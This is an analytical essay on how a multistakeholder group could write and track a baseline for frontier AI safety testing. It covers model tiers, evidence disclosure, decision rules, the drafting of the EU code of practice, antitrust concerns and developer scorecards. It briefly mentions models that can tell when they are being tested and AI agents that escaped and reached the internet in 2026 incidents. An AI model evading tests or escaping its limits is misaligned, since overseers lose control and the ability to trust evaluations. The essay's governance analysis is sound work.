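A baseline that is the same for every model is simple, and nobody can avoid it by choosing a convenient category. But a model that composes music doesn't need a month of tests for biological weapons. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI therefore sorts models into three types: specialised models such as music generators, advanced models (its examples include GPT-4 and Claude), and frontier models that go well beyond the current state of the art. It also distinguishes four ways to release a model, from publishing the weights to keeping the model inside the company.

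For most combinations, the guidance labels some practices "baseline", a suggested minimum, and others "recommended", which go further. In the table, "restricted" means that people can use the model only through a service the developer controls.

| Practice | Specialised, open weights | Advanced, restricted | Frontier, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts red-team the model | Not listed | Baseline | Baseline |
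| The developer selects red-teamers for their independence | Not listed | Recommended | Baseline |
| Outside evaluators get sufficient access, computing power and time | Not listed | Not listed | Baseline |
| The developer sets out its testing plans before development begins | Not listed | Not listed | Baseline |

The requirements sensibly become stricter as the danger grows, but the word "sufficient" has the same weakness as the Seoul promise. Outsiders could not check any of these practices without specific amounts and deadlines.

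A developer can't take back weights that other people have already downloaded. Partnership on AI therefore asks developers of open models to include safety features that users can't easily remove, and suggests watching public forums for signs of trouble. Its guidance has no checklist for frontier models with open weights. Instead, it recommends that developers start with staged and restricted releases until they have some confidence in how they manage the risks.

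Tiers also give developers a reason to aim for a lower tier. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the definitions to reduce their burden. On Partnership on AI's website, developers pick their own tier, although they are instructed to choose the more capable type if a model fits more than one.

The definitions also go out of date. One possible sign of a frontier model is that its abilities significantly exceed the state of the art, so a company that had caught up with the leader might claim to be exempt. Another is that the model can act directly in the real world, which the later checklist in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* calls "agentic AI". This second sign could now apply to an ordinary coding assistant.

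A baseline for frontier developers needs fewer tiers because it already excludes music generators. It could set minimum requirements for every covered model and add a few more for models that cross a capability threshold, as long as someone other than the developer decides which models have crossed it.

### Public evidence or evidence for an auditor

If a developer publishes its evidence, anyone can check it, including people no official would have thought to ask. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that openness about data and methods makes a test easier to reproduce and lets independent experts judge its quality. But it also warns that published details can help attackers, and that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which might then do well on the test from memory.

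The Forum suggests publishing some of the test questions and keeping the rest hidden. Outsiders can then judge the test's quality from the sample, while the hidden questions remain useful. This works less well for findings, because the developer may leave out the one that matters.

Under the Seoul commitments, developers can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or harm their commercial interests to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. These exceptions are reasonable, but each developer decides for itself when they apply. A criterion could make publication the default and require the developer to list every omission with a reason, so that outsiders know what is missing. An auditor would then read the full version and state publicly whether the reasons were good. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only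 if the auditor is independent of the developer.

### Numerical thresholds or reasoned judgement

Other dangerous industries often state acceptable risk as a number. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

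A numerical target makes it obvious when a company has fallen short. Regulators can hold an aircraft to a failure risk of one in a billion because engineers understand how its parts fail. But there is little or no historical data on rare and severe harms from AI, so an estimate of the risk that a model contributes to a pandemic would rest mostly on expert guesses. It would look as precise as the aviation figure, and people might trust it almost as much.

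A developer can instead make a written argument, called a safety case, that sets out step by step why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting and gives evidence for each step. Outsiders can challenge the weakest step, which they can't do with a bare assurance. But two competent reviewers may disagree about the same safety case, and it's still unclear whether the method suits a technology that changes as fast as AI.

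The group can combine approaches, using numbers for effort, such as days of testing and deadlines for reports, and requiring written reasons for judgements about risk. It could also require a safety margin, so that a developer has to act before a model reaches a threshold. The EU's Code of Practice calls for one because tests may understate what a model can do and safeguards may fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

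### What safety frameworks and risk standards lack

The Oxford memo compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The main standards are ISO 31000, which is written for organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The memo also uses standards on product safety and medical devices.

Most frameworks don't define risk, and they seldom explain why a threshold is where it is. Anthropic went further than most by explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Readers usually can't tell how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm, or how a developer combines conflicting results. Even levels within one framework may not be comparable. It's unclear, for example, whether Anthropic's level 4 for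 weapons stood for the same amount of risk as its level 4 for AI research.

Risk-management standards call for this reasoning, but only in the abstract. They describe how to look for risks, whereas a safety framework names the risks and specifies what happens if a test finds one. The standards were mostly written for AI systems with a single purpose. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC's review periods range from three to twelve years. The general standards also lack some practices that developers have devised. For instance, Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them, which saves effort. Ziosi and colleagues also find that the standards rarely include third-party testing, and that the general ones don't explicitly address reporting serious incidents.

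The comparison uses only the published frameworks, and the memo acknowledges several times that companies may do more internally. This limitation matters less for a baseline, since outsiders can't check reasoning that a company keeps to itself.

A group could combine elements of the frameworks and the standards in a single criterion. For biological weapons, it could use the frameworks to specify which ability to test for and what action follows. It would add questions from the standards that each developer has to answer in writing: what harm it has in mind, how likely it thinks the harm is, how sure it is, and how the risk changes once the safeguards are in place. The group would also have to set the point of comparison, since Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use anything from human performance to a competitor's model.

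### When the floor becomes a ceiling

Suppose a developer gives outside testers eight weeks, and a new baseline requires four. A manager who is late with a release could halve the testing, and the company could still truthfully say it meets the baseline. Anthropic's complaint about competitors "blazing ahead" suggests that the temptation to cut testing might be strong.

Under the scoring in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a developer that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score three times the current median. A baseline set near the median would therefore be far below what developers already know how to do.

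The clearest sign of this failure is that companies' testing periods all cluster at exactly the minimum, especially if some were longer before. Another is that a company answers a question about a specific danger by saying it complies with the baseline.

A floor can also have the opposite effect, because it protects a careful developer from rivals that would otherwise do much less. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how low the floor is. The group could follow Partnership on AI and list recommended practices next to the baseline ones, so that customers can see which developers go further. It could also require a developer to announce any reduction towards the minimum, since Zhu's study of revisions suggests that many developers wouldn't mention it otherwise.

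### Compliance on paper

A developer could give two independent teams their 20 days each and still learn very little if it limits how many questions they can ask per hour or gives them weaker tools than its customers will have. The reports would come out on time and contain nothing alarming, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests with less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools may fail to bring out everything a model can do.

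A single report that finds few problems is no evidence of inadequate testing, because the model may be safe. A long series of reports that never lead to changes in a release is more suspicious, particularly if users keep finding problems within days that testers missed in a month. Vague descriptions of the testers' access are also a reason for concern, as are identical paragraphs in the reports on one model after another.

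Having the testers state in their report whether they had what they needed may work better than adding more rules, such as a minimum number of questions per hour. A developer can comply with each new rule without giving testers the access they need. It would also find it harder to get two independent teams to sign a false statement than to fill in a form about access.

### Fixing a criterion before the science is settled

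A criterion can be clear and still measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum says there is "little scientific consensus" on safety testing. If a baseline named one test and a passing score, developers might spend years training models to pass it after researchers had found that it was a poor measure of real harm.

A group could use Ziosi and colleagues' three categories of open problems to decide what to fix now. In the first, researchers haven't reached a consensus. In the second, AI companies' practice conflicts with established risk management, as when they treat a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk. In the third, people broadly agree on what to do but haven't done it properly.

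In the red-teaming criterion, the paper treats the independence of testers as a problem of implementation, and there are already proposals for pooled funding, rotating assignments and a legal right to publish critical findings. The group can therefore write strict rules on independence now. The paper lists the depth of testers' access under lack of consensus, so the clause on fine-tuning should be provisional. Any clause that depends on a particular test of abilities should also be provisional, because researchers don't yet agree on how to keep such tests valid as models improve.

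Ziosi and colleagues point out that an area may have few listed open problems because it is too poorly understood for anyone to state them yet, so a short list doesn't mean that the area is settled.

The group can tell it fixed a criterion too early if two competent teams apply it to the same model and get opposite answers, or if every new model gets the top score. Frequent requests for exemptions are a weaker sign, since developers would ask for those anyway.

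A criterion doesn't need settled science if it requires developers to run the best tests they have and publish how they ran them, without demanding a particular score. Developers could otherwise use the unsettled science as an argument for waiting, and on some questions it may take decades to settle. Partnership on AI does something similar by including incident reporting and outside auditing in its baseline for frontier models, even though it notes that baseline practices for reporting incidents are "still emerging" and that outside auditing "remains an open challenge".

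## Reaching agreement when participants disagree

A criterion with numbers gives people something definite to disagree about. Suppose the evaluators in a group want outside testers to get 20 working days with every frontier model before release, and the developers offer five. Discussion may narrow the gap. For instance, the developers might accept 15 days if minor updates are exempt. But if the two sides still disagree, the outcome depends on the group's decision rule, which the members should choose at the start, before anyone knows which rule would suit their side.

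### Four decision rules

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it. Nobody has to accept a text they think is wrong, but one stubborn member can block any proposal.

Formal standards bodies such as ISO work by consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. The group has to consider objections and try to resolve them, but it doesn't have to satisfy everyone. One evaluator who dislikes the wording can't block the text, but an interest group that keeps up a serious objection probably can. A lot depends on the chair, who has to judge whether a point is important and whether the opposition to it is sustained.

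A supermajority rule requires a set share of the votes, such as two thirds, to pass a proposal. It is easy to apply and protects any minority larger than a third. But it counts members as individuals, so the result depends on how many seats each interest group has. Participants could instead require a majority within each interest group, which protects every group from the others but lets most of one group block what everyone else wants.

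In a hypothetical group with 20 seats, developers, evaluators, governments and civil society hold five each. All five evaluators, all five civil society members and four of the governments vote for a proposal for 20 days of testing, but none of the developers do. The proposal therefore gets 14 of the 20 votes, or 70%.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Fewest members who can block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
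| Unanimity | 20 votes | 1 | Fails |
| Consensus | No sustained opposition on important points | Depends on the chair's judgement | Probably fails |
| Two thirds | 14 votes | 7 | Passes |
| Majority in each group | 3 votes in every group | 3 from the same group | Fails |

Under the two-thirds rule, the developers can't veto the proposal on their own, because blocking it takes seven votes and they have five. If the proposal needs a majority in each group, three of the five developers can block it even when the other 17 members support it. Developers would then keep much of the power they have now.

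Suppose the developers have 12 seats and the other groups share eight. The developers propose cutting the testing to two days and persuade two outsiders, perhaps consultants who hope to work for them. The proposal gets 14 of the 20 votes, or 70%, so it passes under a two-thirds rule even though six of the eight outsiders oppose it. The outsiders can't pass anything without at least six developers. Requiring a majority in each group would stop the proposal. If the other groups have three, three and two seats, two votes can win a majority in only one of them.

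Balance and lack-of-dominance rules like ANSI's are meant to prevent such a distribution of seats, but participants could also protect themselves by requiring both two thirds of all votes and a majority in at least three of the four groups. The 20-day proposal would pass because it has a majority in three groups, and the two-day proposal would fail because it has a majority in two at most. With five seats each, no single group could block a text or pass one on its own. If developers had 12 seats, they could still block a text, because the other eight members couldn't reach the required 14 votes. The combined rule therefore works only if the seats are fairly balanced too.

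But a voting rule can't make a developer follow a text it voted against. If the baseline is voluntary, the developers who lost the vote on testing could ignore the result, and all the participants would know this while negotiating.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most complete real example of developers and outsiders working on the same safety text. The EU's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the drafts (Euronews, 2025), and everyone else gave them feedback. None of the four rules was used to decide what went into the code.

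Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model developers, companies that build on the models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The work took place in four working groups, each with its own chairs and vice-chairs. Participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

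The chairs produced a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that a suggestion they had adopted might still be dropped from the final version. Unchanged passages could also still be revised, since the chairs might not have worked on them yet. The final code came out on 10 July, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that it was adequate.

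Leaving the decision to independent chairs saves time. They finished in a little over nine months, much faster than the committees writing European standards for the AI Act. Chairs can also reject a bad argument however many people make it. But participants who lose can't count votes to find out why, so they look at who had the chairs' attention.

### Complaints about privileged access

The European Commission regarded developers as the code's main addressees, so they had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The Commission promised to share minutes with all participants. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, insiders said they never received the minutes.

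The other participants met the chairs in crowded online sessions. They had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During meetings they could send emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

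Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Both complaints may be right, because developers were a small minority of the participants but had much better access to the people drafting the code. Access probably mattered more than numbers because the participants didn't vote.

The two campaign groups are not neutral, and some of their sources were anonymous, but the Commission confirms the separate workshops on its own pages. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more generous, saying the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the AI Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society.

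The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. Euronews reports that the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. But insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, and anyone who summarises the views of a thousand people has some influence over what the chairs take from them.

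### What changed in the safety chapter

One of the most contentious questions was which risks developers must look for. The second draft divided them into systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and a loss of human oversight, and additional risks that developers could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the compulsory list to the optional one, and the chairs moved it in the third draft. Developers would then have to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's most powerful capabilities.

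Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a lobbying success. It may well be one, but the order of events doesn't prove it, since the chairs could have found the companies' argument convincing. Under a rule that required a majority in each interest group, the companies would also have had to convince civil society groups, many of which strongly opposed making such risks optional.

The third draft also dropped a passage that encouraged larger companies to share their evaluations and related research data. *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, called the change disappointing because sharing helps everyone test models better. But developers didn't get everything they wanted. The draft still had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies found its external risk assessments "burdensome".

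According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the final safety chapter requires developers to have a safety framework before they release a model. The framework must cover when they test, which risks they consider and who is responsible. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, says in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that members of the parliament secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also says that developers won concessions big enough to leave them "no excuse" for not upholding the code.

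### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026 but did not explain the difference. The table shows what the eight major American developers did.

| Decision | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
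| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Nvidia |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed reports that xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach" and that no Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

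Meta and Google both used their signatures as leverage during the drafting. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. After the chairs softened the text, Google signed and Meta didn't. So a group that weakens its baseline to get a developer's signature may still not get it.

### Dilution and recorded dissent

A text becomes diluted when participants keep removing whatever somebody objects to. Suppose a draft has ten clauses and each of four interest groups objects to a different pair. If every group can veto any clause, the draft loses eight clauses, even though three of the four groups supported each one. Voting on the draft as a whole might save them, because a group that likes eight clauses may accept the two it dislikes.

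Participants often keep a disputed clause but weaken its verb. The second draft of the EU code's copyright chapter prohibited uses of a model that infringe copyright. The third only required developers to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output, Corporate Europe Observatory found. The softer wording may be more honest if no developer can guarantee the result, but outsiders will struggle to check whether an effort was reasonable.

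A group that settles on weaker wording can limit the damage by recording dissent. Alongside the agreed text, it publishes how each interest group voted, the stronger wording that lost, and the reasons people gave for rejecting it. Suppose 14 of the 20 members wanted 20 days of testing, but every developer refused and the group settled on ten. The record would show this, so a regulator could later adopt the 20-day requirement, and a hospital could ask its own supplier to meet it. The developers would also have to explain in public why 20 days was too long.

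Recorded dissent would also help participants who are thinking of walking out. Reporters Without Borders left the EU process. Another civil society participant worried that staying would let others "rubber stamp" the text, but also that the minimum requirements might drop further if groups like theirs left. With a published dissent, they could have stayed and shown that they disagreed.

People may compromise less if they have to defend every position in public. The EU held developers' workshops under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. A group could keep its discussions confidential and publish only the final positions. It would also need to limit how many clauses a member can dissent from and still claim to have signed, because otherwise a company could agree to a baseline and dissent from every difficult clause.

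### When a developer stays out

A company that doesn't sign the EU code must still show that it complies with the AI Act, although one civil society representative said the code would be "a joke" if the big developers didn't sign it. A purely voluntary baseline isn't backed by law, so a developer that leaves has no further obligations under it. That developer may also gain an advantage over rivals that spend a month on testing. Anthropic blamed this sort of competition when it dropped its pause pledge.

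The group could let developers sign only part of the text, as xAI did when it signed the part that matters most for a safety baseline. But if the parts are too small, companies will choose the easy ones, such as publishing a policy, and leave out the testing. It makes more sense to divide the text by subject, such as copyright and safety, than by the steps of one process.

The group could also agree at the start that the baseline takes effect once, say, six of the eight largest developers sign. No single company could then block the baseline by refusing, so each would have less reason to expect concessions for signing. Three companies acting together could still block it, so this works best when developers disagree among themselves.

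### What experts can agree on

Another approach is to ask experts first and consider participants' interests later. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds, usually anonymously. After each round they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor, and comparing the rounds shows whether the experts are converging or still disagree. However, experts may change their answers because they were persuaded by a better argument or just because they are tired of being in the minority.

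In 2023, Schuett and colleagues published an early single-round survey on AI safety practices, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans). Of the 92 people they contacted, 51 responded. Among those who answered, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that the companies should have third parties audit their models, and the same share supported red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities.

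That was useful evidence that the ideas weren't eccentric. But a respondent could agree with "third-party model audits" without saying who pays for them, how long they last or whether a bad result stops a release. Three years later, developers and outsiders still disagree about those details.

The Singapore Consensus brings experts together in person. Its 2026 edition grew out of a meeting on 18 and 19 May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The organisers circulated a draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken feedback. Their account of the process doesn't mention a vote or a way to record dissent.

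The participants agreed on research priorities in four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. For example, they want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. If developers had followed that principle strictly, some of the agents in the summer 2026 incidents might never have reached the internet. Bengio and colleagues point out that some of the ten principles are much easier to apply than others.

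The list of contributors is unusually broad, with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. A group that wants Chinese developers to join a baseline could reasonably start with the technical questions that their researchers already study with Western colleagues.

But agreement among selected experts is weaker than agreement among parties with competing interests. The organisers choose whom to invite, and people who think the subject is exaggerated may not be invited or may decline. Experts also usually speak for themselves, whereas a company that signs a baseline commits itself to it. A researcher at Meta, for example, can help write a principle without committing Meta to anything.

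Participants also agree more easily when they give up nothing by agreeing. Bengio and colleagues say that their document is not a policy document and that agreeing on research priorities serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". A baseline requires somebody to delay a release or pay for the tests. When a developer and a trade union accept the same rule despite that, their agreement is much better evidence that the rule will hold.

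Expert agreement can still rule out some arguments, as a developer's own earlier promises can. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A rule requiring these methods would therefore have done more to prevent those incidents than further research.

### What competitors may agree under antitrust law

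Developers can break the law by agreeing on a baseline, because they are competitors agreeing on how to make and release their products. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

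According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a joint promise to slow AI development could count as limiting output under antitrust law, and a good safety reason might not make it legal. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1978 when it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

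This became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on AI companies to pace development together and wrote that some coordination might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that the companies want a narrow waiver for safety standards, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they want a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

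Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in a federal court in California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about waivers (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). In late October, the users were still opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case and go to arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026).

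Officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, argued that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse".

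Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

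The Justice Department is reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has invited developers to bring him their concerns. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter, which states whether the department is likely to challenge a specific plan. Neither the guidance nor a letter would prevent a private lawsuit like the one in California, although a court might find the department's view persuasive.

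The best existing model is a 2014 statement in which the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. An AI baseline's rules on reporting incidents and vulnerabilities closely resemble that kind of sharing. Requiring twenty days of testing before release carries more antitrust risk, because it affects when a product reaches the market. A shared limit on the size of training runs would be riskier still.

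The wording can reduce the risk. A baseline could require each developer to finish its outside tests before release but let it choose its own schedule, so that nobody has to reveal a launch date to a rival. Mondaq similarly advises companies to decide independently, limit what they tell each other and consider whom the arrangement might exclude. Giving outsiders most of the seats should also make the rule look less like a deal between competitors, though it doesn't make the rule lawful. If the law required the same testing, developers would no longer need to agree on it, but smaller companies could still object that the requirement kept them out of the market.

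## Tracking whether developers meet the baseline

To show which developers follow a baseline, someone other than the developers has to keep a tracker, a public record of which commitments or criteria each developer meets. Several groups have already built trackers for AI safety. Because there was no agreed baseline, they scored companies against government commitments, safety frameworks or their own lists of good practice.

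A tracker can record promises, disclosure or conduct. Suppose the baseline gives outside testers 20 working days with every new frontier model. Someone could check whether a developer has promised this, whether it has published evidence of having done it, or whether the testers got their 20 days. Checking a promise takes an afternoon of reading, but checking conduct requires talking to the testers or seeing the developer's records. Most existing scores therefore cover promises and disclosure.

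### What four assessments found

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. On 19 February, a civil society group, The Midas Project (2025), reported in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitments. In December 2025, METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI but not Mistral.

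The non-profit SaferAI scored those twelve policies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria and a scale from 0%, for a practice that the policy doesn't mention, to 100%, for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than firm wording such as "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

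These low scores, including Anthropic's 34%, measure how well the companies' frameworks meet SaferAI's criteria, not how well the companies kept their promises. SaferAI took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no AI company had agreed to meet all of them. One criterion is that a framework should state the most risk the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. All twelve companies scored below 25% on it.

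SaferAI measured only what companies promised, and a company can write a good framework and then ignore it. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, no longer included them.

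*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about meeting the eight White House commitments of 2023. The study split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%) and Apple met four (13%).

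The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. The Forum may have helped them, since it publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also large companies that publish a lot about their models, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some of them may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. But each of the three security indicators had been publicly met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably say more without making their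 weights easier to steal.

The newest of the four is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American scale, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

| Company | Points | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
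|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
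| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The industry as a whole was weakest on "existential safety", which covers a company's preparations for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The index mixes all three kinds of evidence. The grades for current harms depend partly on conduct, because they draw on tests of the models and on how the companies responded to serious incidents. The grades for safety frameworks measure promises. Other indicators record whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, or whether it signed the EU's code of practice. Someone who sees only OpenAI's C can't tell how much of it came from behaving safely and how much from signing codes and publishing documents.

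| Assessment | Published | Companies | Mostly measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 | Promises | Most missed at least one component |
| Wang and colleagues | August 2025 | 16 | Disclosure | Average 53%, range 13% to 83% |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | December 2025 | 12 | Promises | Median 18%, range 8% to 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | 9 | All three | F to C+ |

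The percentages are not comparable with each other. One team gave OpenAI 83% and another gave it 33%, mainly because the first asked whether OpenAI had shown that it kept some fairly easy promises, and the second asked whether its framework would satisfy an expert on nuclear safety.

### Running a tracker, step by step

Whoever keeps the tracker should fix the criteria and a cut-off date before looking at any company. The White House commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to work out many of their criteria while scoring. For the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, they decided that a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. This reading was sensible, but a company could reasonably have read the promise differently. Scorers would avoid most of this work if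 the group had already written its baseline as criteria.

The criteria also need a rule for companies they don't apply to. The highest average in the White House study, 92%, was for watermarks and other ways to mark AI-made sound and images. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they passed without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%. Marking criteria "not applicable" in such cases, and leaving them out of both the score and the total, would have avoided the problem.

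A cut-off date for evidence treats all developers alike, but readers have to keep it in mind. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its July grades don't reflect the escaped agents that developers disclosed later that summer. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause.

The next step is gathering evidence. Wang and colleagues used only documents from the companies, which they found by hand and with an AI search tool. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. The Future of Life Institute also used news reports, outside research and a 35-question survey. News reports can show when a company doesn't do what it claims, but journalists write much more about OpenAI than about Z.ai. For a baseline on outside testing, the best evidence would come from the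 testers, who can state how many days they were given.

At least two people should then score every company independently. In the White House study, two researchers each made 480 yes-or-no judgements and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 cases and settled on a score for each. This much disagreement over yes-or-no questions is a good reason to word the criteria in detail, even though that makes them tedious to negotiate.

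SaferAI had one researcher produce the first scores for most criteria and two others review them. This takes less time than having all three score independently, but reviewers who have already seen a score may be reluctant to change it. The Future of Life Institute averaged its experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a company got a C because every expert thought it mediocre or because some gave it an A and others an F. Publishing the range of grades without the experts' names would show how much they disagreed.

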